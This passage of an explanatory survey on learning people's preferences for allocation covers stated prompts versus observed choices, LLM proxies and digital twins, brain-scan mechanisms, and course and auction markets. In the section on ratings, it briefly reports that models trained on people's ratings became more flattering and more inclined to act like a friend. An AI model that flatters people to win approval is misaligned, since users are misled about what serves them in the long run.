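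Participants also decided whether an agent should use their choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. A system could help by testing both methods on a few choices it had set aside and showing the user the scores.

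The researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except that prompts written by GPT scored only 71%, no better than people's own. GPT reached 74% when it read Claude's prompts, so those prompts were useful to a model other than Claude.

### How much does the lottery result show?

Predictions based on a person's choices were only slightly more accurate than those based on a short written prompt. Compared with knowing nothing about the person, the prompt added 6 percentage points of accuracy and 13 choices added 9, so the prompt provided about two thirds of the benefit. Over 13 questions, the 3-point difference amounts to about 0.4 of a correct prediction per person.

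Lotteries are also a favourable case for learning from choices. All the relevant facts were on the screen as numbers, and the new pairs resembled the old ones. The program largely has to learn matters of degree, such as how much extra money makes up for a given risk, and people are bad at stating these. For tastes in articles, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that answering questions, especially open ones, led to significantly better predictions than labelling examples. Someone who likes cycling can say so in one word, while an observer might have to show her dozens of articles before noticing.

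The two studies also differed in how people said what they wanted. Ellis and Huang's participants wrote without help or follow-up questions, so their result is stronger evidence against relying on unaided prompts than against asking people what they want. More people than not found the interviews about Bluesky feeds an improvement on their first description, which suggests that help would have narrowed the gap.

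A more basic problem is that the experiment treats people's later choices as the truth about what they want. Suppose the same test were run with the smart pantry, and the owner wrote "no more Doritos" and then ate some. A program that had studied her past snacks would have predicted this correctly, while one that followed her note would have been wrong. By this measure, inferring preferences from choices works better than asking wherever people regularly do things they regret. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it would be unclear what people truly prefer where temptation, or the wish to look good, makes what they say differ from what they choose. This probably matters little for lotteries, but it would matter a lot for food, phones or money.

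Ratings have a similar bias. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 people who had rated answers two years earlier to compare models. Models trained on those ratings beat an untrained version, which in turn beat a version with a personal profile in its prompt. This is weak evidence against asking people to say what they want, because the profiles contained only demographic details, or those details plus a summary written by another model. The version with profiles also gave shorter answers, which explains most of its disadvantage. Training on ratings also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. People reward both traits in a short test but may not want them in the long run.

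People's descriptions of how an AI system should behave were fairly stable over the same period. When shown what they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from what they deliberately told it or rated (an average of 74 on a 100-point scale) than from their chat history or personal characteristics (52).

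### "Factual" or "shorter"?

Some ways of telling an AI system what you want are much more useful than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as being factual or creative, and then rated about 29,000 answers. The researchers chose a measurable feature to stand for each quality, such as the count of numbers and names for factual answers. On average, people who said they valued a quality more did not reward its feature more in their ratings.

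Participants' stated priorities were still informative. Those who gave a quality relatively high priority gave better ratings to models that other participants had found strong in it. They seem to have known what they valued, but a program couldn't detect this by counting numbers and names.

Length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, but the survey did not include it. People did mention it in their comments, and participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings. Asking Ana what she would change about last month's roster may therefore work better than asking how much she values work-life balance.

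Even so, the researchers learned little about individuals from either words or ratings. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. Most participants had supplied only about six conversations, too few to learn much from when each is about a different subject.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found that people misjudged what drove their own choices. Fifty people each made 15 choices between two emails, picking the one they would rather have AI help with, and then ranked the factors that had mattered. They ranked urgency first, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency did not. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for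 giving every factor equal weight and 61.3% for weights taken from their behaviour.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. On average, participants ranked urgency 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they hardly put one above the other. The researchers also found hints that people wanted help with urgent emails when these were routine, but not when they were unusual. If so, urgency made people want help more in some cases and less in others, and a single weight would cancel out these effects. "Help me with urgent emails if they're routine" would have described this preference well, but a ranking of four factors can't express that condition.

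People may also have tastes that nobody can fully describe. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people use but cannot readily put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 2026) looked for signs of it in 317 million real judgements, such as which jokes readers upvoted and which academic papers reviewers accepted. They had language models search for criteria that could be written down, then compared predictions from those criteria with predictions from a model trained directly on the texts and judgements.

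Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These preferences were shared by groups, so the figures don't measure how well one person can describe her own. They do suggest, though, that the success of Claude's prompts for lotteries wouldn't carry over to every field. For a short story, examples may convey preferences that no description can.

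### Limits, reasons and new options

Stating preferences in words has advantages that don't show up in tests of how well a system predicts similar choices. Suppose Ana has dialysis on Thursday evenings. Her record shows no Thursday evening shifts, which could mean that she slightly dislikes them, that nobody has offered her one, or that she can't work them at all. If a program scores this as a dislike of −3, it will assign her a Thursday evening shift that comes with a bonus scored at +4. Ana can prevent this with one sentence saying she can't work then, provided the program treats it as a firm rule. Tiwari and colleagues' system removes every option that breaks a firm rule before making a recommendation.

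But somebody has to check that the system follows instructions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people an assistant that drew up plans for everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock and having it installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers had arranged for two of every three plans to break a stated requirement. For example, a plan might let a user install the lock herself, as she wanted, but have it arrive after two weeks.

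People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent less time reading the plans, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. They accepted 76% of the correct plans without changes, compared with 61% among people who had answered none, which is reasonable because the plans now matched their preferences. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty plans, compared with 39%. They were most likely to accept a fault when it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Seeing the assistant follow one wish seems to have reassured them that it had also followed a related requirement. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an interview, and a program, not the user, should check firm requirements separately.

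People can also explain why they want something. Knowing why Ana wants mornings would help a program judge whether the new split shift will suit her. In the heart transplant study, people's explanations did not improve predictions, but the new questions in that study, as in the lottery study, were similar to the old ones. Reasons should help most when the options change, and neither study tested that. Reasons can also mislead, since people sometimes give plausible ones that had no effect on what they chose.

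Finally, people can ask for things that nobody has offered them. If Ana says she would take a pay cut for a four-day week, that doesn't prove she would, but it gives the manager a reason to offer her the trade and find out.

A system that has both Ana's words and her record needs a rule for when they disagree. Ellis and Huang found that the prompt and the choices led Claude to different predictions in 25% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 28%. When given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of its conflicting cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. They suggest that differences in the two companies' training may explain this, but they didn't test it. Two assistants with the same information about Ana could therefore give her different shifts, and she wouldn't know why. This matters more if the assistant also bargains for her, or if a program computes the whole roster from such descriptions.

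It would be better to set the rule deliberately. The system should go by what Ana says about what she can't do and which habits she is trying to break, but her choices are a better guide to how much of one thing she would give up for another. When it isn't clear which to use, the system can show her the conflict and ask, "You said you were flexible, but you've swapped out of your last four evening shifts. Should I stop giving you evenings?"

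## Can preferences be learned without asking people or watching them choose?

An allocator sometimes has neither answers nor choices to work from. A new worker has no shift record, an unconscious patient can't answer questions, and someone who would have to pay more if she admitted wanting something has a reason to keep quiet. To get around this, researchers have scanned people's brains while they looked at the options and used language models to predict what people want.

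### Catching a lie with a brain scan

Suppose Ana and nine colleagues are considering a $50 air conditioner for their staff room. Everyone will enjoy it whether or not they helped pay, which makes it a public good. If the manager charges people in proportion to how much they say they value it, Ana, who values it at $9, does better to say $1 and let the others pay. If enough of them do this, they run into the free-rider problem, where the stated values add up to less than $50 and nobody gets air conditioning, even if it is worth $70 to the group.

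Economists have proved that no rule based only on people's reports can completely solve the problem of deciding when a group should buy a shared good. Such a rule would have to make the group buy the good exactly when it is worth the cost, make honest reporting each person's best choice whatever the others do, cover the cost from the group's own payments, and leave nobody worse off on average for taking part.

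Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, added brain scans as a source of information about what people value. Ten people had their brains scanned with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In each of 50 rounds, a screen showed them what an imaginary public good was worth to them in real money, either a low amount ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). They then reported "low" or "high". A program classified the value as low or high from the scan alone, and people paid more tax when their report disagreed with the program's result.

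The program wasn't good at guessing. In a trial run it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simplified version of the rule shows why that can be enough. Say that lying saves Ana an amount *L*, that a mismatch between her report and the guess costs her a fine *F*, and that the program is right with probability *a*. She pays the fine with probability 1 − *a* if she is honest and *a* if she lies, so honesty is better on average if

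(2*a* − 1) × *F* > *L*.

At 60% accuracy, the fine must be more than five times what she would save by lying, and at 55%, more than ten times. The only accuracy at which no fine works is 50%. Krajbich then proved more generally that any informative signal of people's values can overcome the impossibility result.

Participants reported truthfully almost every time. The group gained 93% of what a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved, compared with 23% for the best possible rule without scans.

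But the weaker the signal, the more often honest people are fined. At 60% accuracy, two honest reports in five disagree with the guess, and people who dislike risk might refuse to take part. In the main experiment, the program was right only 56% of the time, and the margin of error was wide enough that it may have done no better than chance. Participants got no feedback and estimated its accuracy at 64%. Their honesty therefore depended on their belief in the scanner, which an allocator might not be able to maintain if it used the scanner every month.

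The program's task was also easy, because it only had to distinguish large numbers from small ones that people had just seen on a screen. The people did not have to work out how much they would enjoy something like air conditioning. In a Caltech news release, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote. But *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (Khaw, Grab and colleagues, 2015) found that the values people stated for environmental proposals did not correlate with activity in the brain areas that track how much people value other goods.

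Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation might work in place of a brain signal, and a prediction from Ana's records could too, as long as she couldn't manipulate it. She would still be asked what she prefers, and the prediction would keep her answers honest. Other payments that reward honesty don't need such a signal, but they lack at least one of the four properties.

### Predicting choices from a scan

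In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) tried to infer each person's tastes from brain activity. Hungry volunteers looked at pictures of 100 snacks in a scanner, without knowing that they would later have to choose between them. They then made 50 choices between pairs of snacks, and one of those choices was carried out. For each of the 27 people with usable scans, the researchers fitted a statistical model relating brain activity to 48 of the choices and used it to predict the other two, repeating this until they had predicted all 50.

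The predictions were right 68% of the time for just over half of the participants and no better than chance for the rest. Smith and colleagues were more successful at predicting the group's average liking for each snack, because individual noise tends to cancel out in an average.

They didn't test whether the scans added anything to what people could have told them. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* (2020), a study of speed dating, did test this. People's reported impressions of the faces they saw predicted whom they later chose, but activity in two brain areas associated with value did not, either alone or combined with the reports.

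Even a much better scanner would not settle what people really want. To build a decoder, researchers need examples with known answers, which they get from people's choices or ratings, or from values the researchers set. A decoder trained on the choices of the smart pantry's owner would learn her Doritos habit too. When a scan and a statement disagree, as they did for the environmental proposals, either could be misleading, and researchers can't tell which by running more scans.

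### Choosing between life stories

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people write about their lives, including novels, obituaries and complaints about work. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had learned what people want from life. They showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short biographies and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They based the biographies on 28 templates and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, and the researchers collected its answers before the human results were published, so it couldn't have memorised them.

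GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice more often than another person did. The model agreed with a person about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned before answering, while two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time.

That is less surprising given how noisy people's answers are. When the researchers repeated a pair four weeks later, people made the same choice only 74% of the time, as if they were answering at random in 30% of cases. With this noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the same life in a pair. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning, though both figures are uncertain.

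On these estimates, someone who always knew which life the majority preferred would predict 71% of individual answers correctly, and someone who knew each person's own preference would predict 85%. GPT-5.4 came close to 71%, but it could not have reached 85% without information about the individual.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life. GPT-5.4 valued longevity 44% more highly than people did when it answered directly, a difference that could be due to chance, and 126% more highly when it reasoned first. If people would give up 10% of their income for a little more time, the model's estimates would be roughly 14% and 23%. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting choices but worse at estimating this trade-off. The researchers also tested older and smaller OpenAI models, whose estimates ranged from 72% too low to 42%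 too high. An allocator that relied on a model to weigh money against years of life would therefore get very different policies depending on which model it used and whether the model reasoned first.

Giving GPT-5.4 more information about each person didn't help much. The researchers gave it the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, hard work and long life. With all this information, agreement rose slightly for direct answers and fell slightly for reasoned ones. The details changed many of the model's choices but didn't bring it much closer to the people it was meant to represent.

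### Digital twins

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model far more information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, they interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the model each transcript, and had it answer survey questions as that person. The simulations matched 69% of people's answers to a standard social survey. People matched 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. By the same measure, simulations based only on demographic details were about 71% as accurate.

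A program can get a high score of this kind without being able to tell individuals apart. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a program that predicts "agree" for everybody will be right 80% of the time.

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Detailed personal information made the twins somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but hardly better at predicting a particular person's answer or the group average.

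The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies used different measures and covered different topics. A long interview may reveal a person's politics, which many survey questions touch on, without revealing how she'll respond to an unfamiliar product. Twins also still depend on asking people questions, since they reuse old answers for new purposes. This is harder than what an LLM proxy does when it has the person's own description of what she wants from this allocation.

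### Guessing how people voted

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects to fund. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, asked whether language models could choose projects without seeing the votes. They used 24 experimental ballots, each with about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. In one version, the models received the project details, the budget and each voter's age, sex and education, but no votes.

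The researchers compared the models' selections with those of a simple algorithm that funds the projects with the most support per dollar. Three large open models averaged 68% of the algorithm's score without the votes and 67% with them.

The votes still appear to have mattered, because the algorithm used them and did far better. The models often handled the votes badly. In one case, a model told to follow the algorithm stopped after spending $137,000, while the algorithm spent $481,400. The 68% result doesn't show that the models knew what voters wanted, because costs varied widely and buying only the cheapest projects might also have scored well. The study doesn't include that comparison.

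A more direct test is how well the models identified the most popular projects. Depending on the model and prompt, they found 31% to 47% of the top quarter, 45% to 62% of the top half and 49% to 73% of the top three quarters. Picking the same number at random would find about 25%, 50% and 75%. The models could therefore identify some of the favourites but gave little indication of how the rest ranked. Newer models might do better, but a program given only age, sex and education has to make the same guess for two 40-year-old women with degrees, even if they vote differently.

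### Why a good average can misallocate

A city choosing projects for everyone may need only the vote totals for its algorithm, but an allocator that gives different things to different people needs to know who prefers what. Suppose 100 people apply for two kinds of job, with 50 places in each, and 80 of them prefer the first kind. If the allocator knows only the 80–20 split, it has to assign people at random, and on average 50 of them get the job they prefer. If it knows who prefers which, it can give the second kind of job to all 20 people who want it, and 70 people get the job they prefer.

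Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, divide an option's value into a part people share and a part particular to each person. They scanned small groups deciding which crowdfunding projects to support or which videos to watch, then offered the same options to much larger groups online. Activity in a brain area linked to early emotional reactions forecast what the online groups would choose, even when their members differed demographically from the people scanned. Activity in another area helped predict the scanned people's own choices, but not the online groups' choices.

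The shared part is useful to a company deciding how many videos of each kind to make. But it can't help a manager decide which of three workers gets which of three shifts, because it contributes the same amount to the total however she assigns them:

total value = shared value of the three shifts + each worker's personal difference for the shift she gets.

In the shift example, evenings are worth 0.53 on average, but Ana values them 0.37 above the average and Ben 0.33 below it. Those differences alone make it better to give evenings to Ana. A manager who knew the exact averages but nothing about Ana or Ben could do no better than the random draw.

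Averages can still save the manager some questions. If there is good reason to trust a model's prediction that nearly everyone prefers mornings, she can skip that question and ask each worker how much they would mind working an evening.

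## How much must people communicate to get a good allocation?

A manager with three shifts to fill can learn most of what she needs by asking each worker how much they would mind working an evening. If each worker takes several shifts a week, she needs to know much more, because the value of one shift may depend on the others. Ana might like two evenings in a row but hate an evening followed by a morning.

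*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) uses shoes as an example. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth a lot together and very little apart, while two pairs may be worth less than twice as much as one. To describe such preferences fully, a person has to value every combination of items, or bundle, that she could receive. Each item is either in a bundle or not, so *n* items make 2ⁿ − 1 bundles, not counting the empty one. Ten items make 1,023 bundles, and 30 make over a billion. Valuing all the bundles for 30 items would take 34 years at one per second without a break.

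An allocator rarely needs to know each person's value for every bundle, but it is difficult to work out which few questions to ask. Blum and colleagues describe a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but no more than $50 if even one item were missing. The only other bidder would pay at most $50 for everything. Splitting the set is therefore worth at most $100 in total, no more than the complete set is worth to the collector, so the allocator can give it all to the collector without asking about the other bundles.

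### Asking for values and asking for choices

A person answers a *value query* by saying what a bundle of items is worth to them, and a *demand query* by saying which items they would take if each had a given price.

People answer a value query with a number, and they are easily swayed when they have to name one. In a demand query, the person instead chooses a bundle at given prices. If she has to buy what she picks, her answer is as much a real choice as a purchase in a shop. That one choice also indicates that she likes the bundle at least as much as every other, after subtracting the prices. But demand queries reduce communication more than thinking, because she has to search for the best bundle herself, and with 30 items she can't consider them all.

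The two kinds of question work well together. Suppose an office is getting rid of a desk, a chair and a lamp, and only Ana and Ben want them. Ana values them at $30, $20 and $25, and values any combination at the sum of its items. Ben would pay $70 for the desk and chair together, but only $10 for either without the other, and $15 for the lamp. The manager asks Ana for her three values and then offers Ben the furniture at those prices. He takes the desk and chair, which cost $50 and are worth $70 to him, and leaves the lamp to Ana. This gives a total value of $95, the highest possible.

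This works because the price Ben faces for each item is exactly what Ana would lose by giving it up, so he takes items only when he gains more than she loses. Blum and colleagues, who credit the method to the computer scientist Noam Nisan, point out that it needs only one value query per item and one demand query, or 11 questions for ten items. But it works only for two people, and only if one of them values any set of items at the sum of their separate values.

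### Why an allocator has to find prices

Without such an assumption, the allocator may need an enormous amount of information. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal supporting prices, at which nobody would rather have something else and no other allocation would bring in more money.

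For example, suppose a manager has one desk and wants to give it to whoever values it more. She asks Ana and Ben whether it is worth at least $40 to them. If Ana says yes and Ben says no, the manager knows that Ana should have it, although she doesn't know exactly how much either of them would pay. She also knows that at a price of $40 Ana would buy the desk and Ben wouldn't. Now suppose she has learned only that Ana values it at $35 or more and Ben at $45 or less. She can't be sure who should get it, because Ana might value it at $36 and Ben at $44. To be sure, she needs answers that leave no overlap between Ana's possible values and Ben's. At any price between those two ranges, only the person who values the desk more would buy it.

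The general argument is similar. Suppose people's answers have shown that one allocation is best. For each alternative, the allocator can work out the largest amount by which each person could prefer it to the chosen allocation, given her answers, and charge her that much extra for it. Nobody will then want to switch. No alternative can bring in more money, either. If one did, people's answers would be consistent with that alternative being worth more to the group, so they couldn't have shown that the chosen allocation was best.

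Nobody has to pay these prices or even calculate them, and the result holds even if everyone tells the truth. As Segal explains in a survey of this research, an allocator can also use prices to check a proposal by showing each person a set of alternatives within a budget and asking whether she would rather have any of them than what the proposal gives her.

One price is enough to allocate the desk, but allocating many items may require a separate price for every bundle, and different prices for different people. Nisan and Segal show that with two people and no restrictions on their preferences, finding the best allocation can take as many numbers as fully describing one person's preferences, however well the questions are chosen. For 30 items, that is again over a billion numbers.

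Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one doesn't necessarily reduce how much people must communicate. With two people, an allocator can always get at least half the possible value by giving every item to whoever values the full set more. This works because, in the best division, at least one person's share is worth half the total or more to her, and she values the full set at least as much as that share. But Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing any larger fraction requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

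These are worst cases, and the allocator can avoid them if it knows enough about people's preferences beforehand. If items are substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never makes anybody want less of another, then one price per item is enough and the allocator can find the prices fairly quickly. A left shoe and a right shoe aren't substitutes, because someone who can't afford the left one won't want the right one. If the allocator knows only that each extra item adds less value than the one before, finding the exact best allocation can still take exponential communication. If the items are identical and people care only about how many they get, the allocator can come as close to the best allocation as it likes with very little information. Going from a thousand items to a million only about doubles the number of bits it needs.

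The same limit applies to language models. Short paragraphs can describe only a tiny fraction of the possible preferences over 30 items. A short paragraph will be enough if most real people's preferences fall within that fraction and the model correctly infers what people leave out.

### Buying chances of a shift

When each person receives only one thing, bundles don't matter, so one number per option describes a person's preferences completely, including their strength. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) shows how to use those numbers without real money. Everyone gets a budget of pretend money to spend on chances of getting each position.

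In the shift example, the morning is worth 1 to everyone and the night 0, while the evening is worth 0.9 to Ana, 0.2 to Ben and 0.5 to Cleo. Suppose each worker has a budget of 1, and the prices are 2 for the morning, 1 for the evening and 0 for the night. Each worker's chances of getting the three shifts must add up to 1. A worker can therefore buy the evening for certain, spend the whole budget on a half chance of the morning and take a free half chance of the night, or mix these two options.

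Ana values the evening at 0.9 and the gamble at 0.5, so she chooses the evening. Ben values the evening at only 0.2, so he chooses the gamble. Cleo values them equally, so the allocator can give her whichever fills the roster.

| | Gets | Expected utility | With random picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Evening | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Ben | Half a chance of morning, half of night | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Cleo | Half a chance of morning, half of night | 0.5 | 0.50 |

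The chances of each shift add up to one, so a coin toss between Ben and Cleo completes the roster. Nobody could have expected to lose by switching from random picking to this market, because a one-in-three chance of each shift costs (2 + 1 + 0)/3, or 1, and anyone could have bought that.

The requests fit the roster only if the prices are right. If an evening shift cost 0.8, Ana and Cleo would both want mostly evenings and would together ask for 1.67 evening shifts, but there is only one. If an evening shift cost 1.2, nobody could afford a whole one. A program can find the right prices by raising the price of shifts with too many requests and lowering the price of shifts with too few until the requests fit the roster.

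Hylland and Zeckhauser concluded that it was simpler to ask people for their utilities and let a program simulate the market than to have people buy the chances themselves. Ana has to supply only three numbers, and two of them are always 1 and 0. They thought a full description of someone's preferences would be too unwieldy for an ordinary market, where people buy bundles of many goods.

Ana's 0.9 doesn't have to be accurate either. At these prices, she would buy the evening if she valued it at anything over 0.5. A manager who has the right prices can therefore replace the standard gamble with one demand query: "Would you rather have the evening for certain, or toss a coin between the morning and the night?" The gain over random picking comes from differences in people's answers. If everyone valued evenings at 0.5, as Cleo does, each person's expected value would be 0.5 under either method.

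This procedure also avoids comparing one person's utilities with another's. The easygoing Ana, whose utilities are all a tenth as large, would still buy the evening, whereas an allocator that maximised the total on a common scale would put her on nights. An allocator that sets equal budgets doesn't have to judge whose wants matter more, but it does judge that everyone should have the same buying power. If it disagrees, it can hand out unequal budgets. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) shows that the scope to gain by misreporting vanishes as markets of this kind grow.

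### Course schedules at Wharton

Business students need several courses at once, so a market for course places also has to deal with bundles. The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania used to run an auction in which students bid points for each course. The economist Eric Budish proposed an alternative that gives students nearly equal budgets of pretend money. Students report their preferences, and a program searches for prices at which the courses roughly fill up, then gives each student her favorite schedule among those she can afford. In a typical semester, a student could have hundreds of millions of possible schedules, so nobody can rank them all.

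Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested a form that lets students report their preferences without ranking every possible schedule. A student scores each course she wants from 1 to 100, and the program adds up the scores of the courses in a schedule. She can also add or subtract points for a pair of courses. If she wants either of two accounting classes but not both, for example, she can subtract enough points to cancel the value of the second. The experiment had 25 course sections, which gave up to 53,130 ways to choose five, but a student had to enter at most 25 scores and any adjustments for pairs.

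The researchers recruited 132 MBA students, who used both the old auction and the new mechanism to choose a schedule from real courses. They had ten minutes to fill in the form. Afterwards they said which schedule they preferred in each of up to 19 pairs. The researchers took these answers as the students' true preferences and checked whether the forms predicted them.

The forms got 84% of the comparisons right, and 92% of those in which a student strongly preferred one schedule. When a form was wrong, the typical error was 38 points, roughly a third of the value of a favourite course. The forms were accurate enough for the new mechanism to do somewhat better than the old one, but the students' mistakes removed much of its advantage. The table shows how many students did better under each mechanism, first according to their comparisons and then according to their forms. Envy means preferring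 another student's schedule to one's own.

| Measure | New mechanism better | Old auction better |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own schedule, by comparisons | 56 | 42 |
| Student's own schedule, by forms | 79 | 35 |
| Less envy, by comparisons | 40 | 23 |
| Less envy, by forms | 35 | 4 |

If the forms had been accurate, students would have preferred their own schedules under the new mechanism by more than two to one. The actual lead of 56 to 42 could be due to chance, although the new mechanism led in six of the eight sessions and tied in the other two. No real schedule depended on the students' answers, so some may not have tried very hard. Budish and Kessler argue that careless answers would tend to hide the new mechanism's advantage rather than create one.

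Strength of preference caused the most trouble. Sometimes the order of a student's scores is enough to rank two schedules. If one contains her first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices and the other her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth, the one with her first choice must be better. But comparing her top two courses plus her eighth, ninth and tenth with her third to seventh requires knowing how much she likes each one. Forms were 21 percentage points more likely to be wrong when the prediction depended on strength of preference. Some of these comparisons were closer, but the difference was still 15 points after the researchers allowed for that.

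Students also rarely used the adjustments for pairs. The typical student made none, and the average was about one. They may have cared little about combinations, or they may not have thought to mention any.

The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the new mechanism, which it introduced in 2013 as Course Match. Between the old auction's last year and the new mechanism's first, the share of students who called the course allocation system effective rose from 24% to 53%, and the share who thought it allowed a fair allocation rose from 28% to 65%. The surveys were from different years and had no control group, but the changes are large.

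### Letting a program choose the questions

Since students compare two schedules more reliably than they fill in a form, an allocator can use a few comparisons to correct the form. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier system that does this. The earlier system trains a small neural network on each student's form to predict how much she would value any schedule. It then asks her to compare pairs of schedules and retrains the network on her answers.

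The system can't ask about every pair of schedules, so it has to pick useful ones. The method that worked best for Soumalias and colleagues, double Thompson sampling, draws two sets of values that both fit the data it has on a student. It finds the best schedule under each set and asks which of the two she prefers. If the data don't show whether she prefers finance or marketing, it will ask her to compare a promising finance schedule with a promising marketing one. It won't ask about schedules that are almost certainly bad.

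In their simulations, questions chosen this way raised the value of students' schedules by 19%, compared with about 10% for random questions and 11% for questions chosen to be as informative as possible. The margins of error were wide, but the result makes sense because the allocator is looking for a student's best schedule, and much of what it could learn about her preferences doesn't help with that, just as it didn't need to know what the collector would pay for half a set.

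Soumalias and colleagues mainly wanted to spare students the questions altogether. A student would fill in the form and write one description of what she wanted. A language model, called an LLM proxy, would then use the description to answer about 300 comparisons for her.

The students were simulated, with known preferences, and the researchers gave them errors on the form as frequent and serious as those Budish and Kessler had found. A language model, Llama 3.1, turned each student's preferences into a first-person description without exact numbers, and a proxy read it. Adding the description to the form raised the value of a student's schedule by 19% in the main test and by up to 22% with other combinations of models. The earlier system gained 14% from 20 comparisons that the simulated students answered themselves.

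The proxy answered about 72% of the comparisons correctly, which was enough because the training method allows for wrong answers. But in a separate test with artificial error rates, 60% accuracy raised the value of a schedule by only 4%, and 55% accuracy lowered it by 14%. To reach 72%, the proxy had to follow a template that made it list the courses in each schedule and check them against the student's wishes before choosing. Without the template, it was right about 60% of the time.

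The comparison also favours the descriptions. The simulated students made mistakes on the form, but the model wrote their descriptions from their true preferences, including which courses went well together. Real people leave things out, as the short prompts in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment show. When the researchers roughly halved the number of mistakes on the form and made the rest much less serious, the gain fell to 4% and could have been due to chance. A description may therefore help mainly where the form works badly. The researchers also gave every course unlimited places, so the test measured how well the program learned each student's preferences, not how well it divided scarce places between students.

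### Simulated bidders

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) did include competition in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*. They ran auctions with three bidders and six items, such as jams or electric scooters. Six items make 63 bundles, few enough for the researchers to work out every bidder's value for every bundle and so identify the best allocation.

The auction works in rounds. Each bidder has a proxy, which estimates what she would pay for various bundles and reports this to the auctioneer. The auctioneer uses the reports to calculate the best allocation and a set of prices. Each proxy then checks whether its bidder is satisfied with what she would get at her prices. If she isn't, the proxy learns more about what she wants and revises its report. The auction ends when every bidder is satisfied.

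The researchers compared several proxies by how many times each had to consult its bidder before the auction reached 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Consultations per bidder |
|---|---|
| Classical algorithm using value and demand queries | 10 |
| Language model choosing the same kinds of query | About 10 |
| Language model that also guesses values for other bundles | 4 |
| The same, after one open question | 2 |

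The best proxy therefore needed about a fifth as many consultations as the classical algorithm. The improvement came from guessing, since a language model that only chose the questions did no better than the algorithm. A model told that someone wants a tablet to draw on can guess that she will pay more for it with a stylus, while the classical algorithm has to ask about each bundle. Nisan and Segal's theorem doesn't rule out savings from this kind of prior knowledge. The proxies also reduced their guesses by a quarter to avoid bidding more than an item was worth to the bidder.

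Huang and colleagues tried a proxy that began by guessing a bidder's values and switched to the classical algorithm after ten rounds. Its estimate was better than the classical algorithm's for most of the process, but the classical algorithm learned the exact values slightly sooner, by about ten consultations. An allocator should let the model guess if it has time for only a few questions, but it will have to question the bidder anyway if it needs precise values.

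All 27 bidders were simulated, and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, played both the bidders and their proxies. It invented each bidder's tastes, refined them until they were clear and consistent, assigned dollar values to some bundles and then answered the proxy's questions. Real bidders are vaguer, and a model may be better at guessing tastes that it made up itself. A Google model that read the same descriptions gave broadly similar values, so GPT-4o-mini wasn't the only model that could interpret them. But that doesn't show that two open-ended questions would be enough for a person. The researchers also assumed that bidders answered truthfully.

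### 781 workers and 50 tasks

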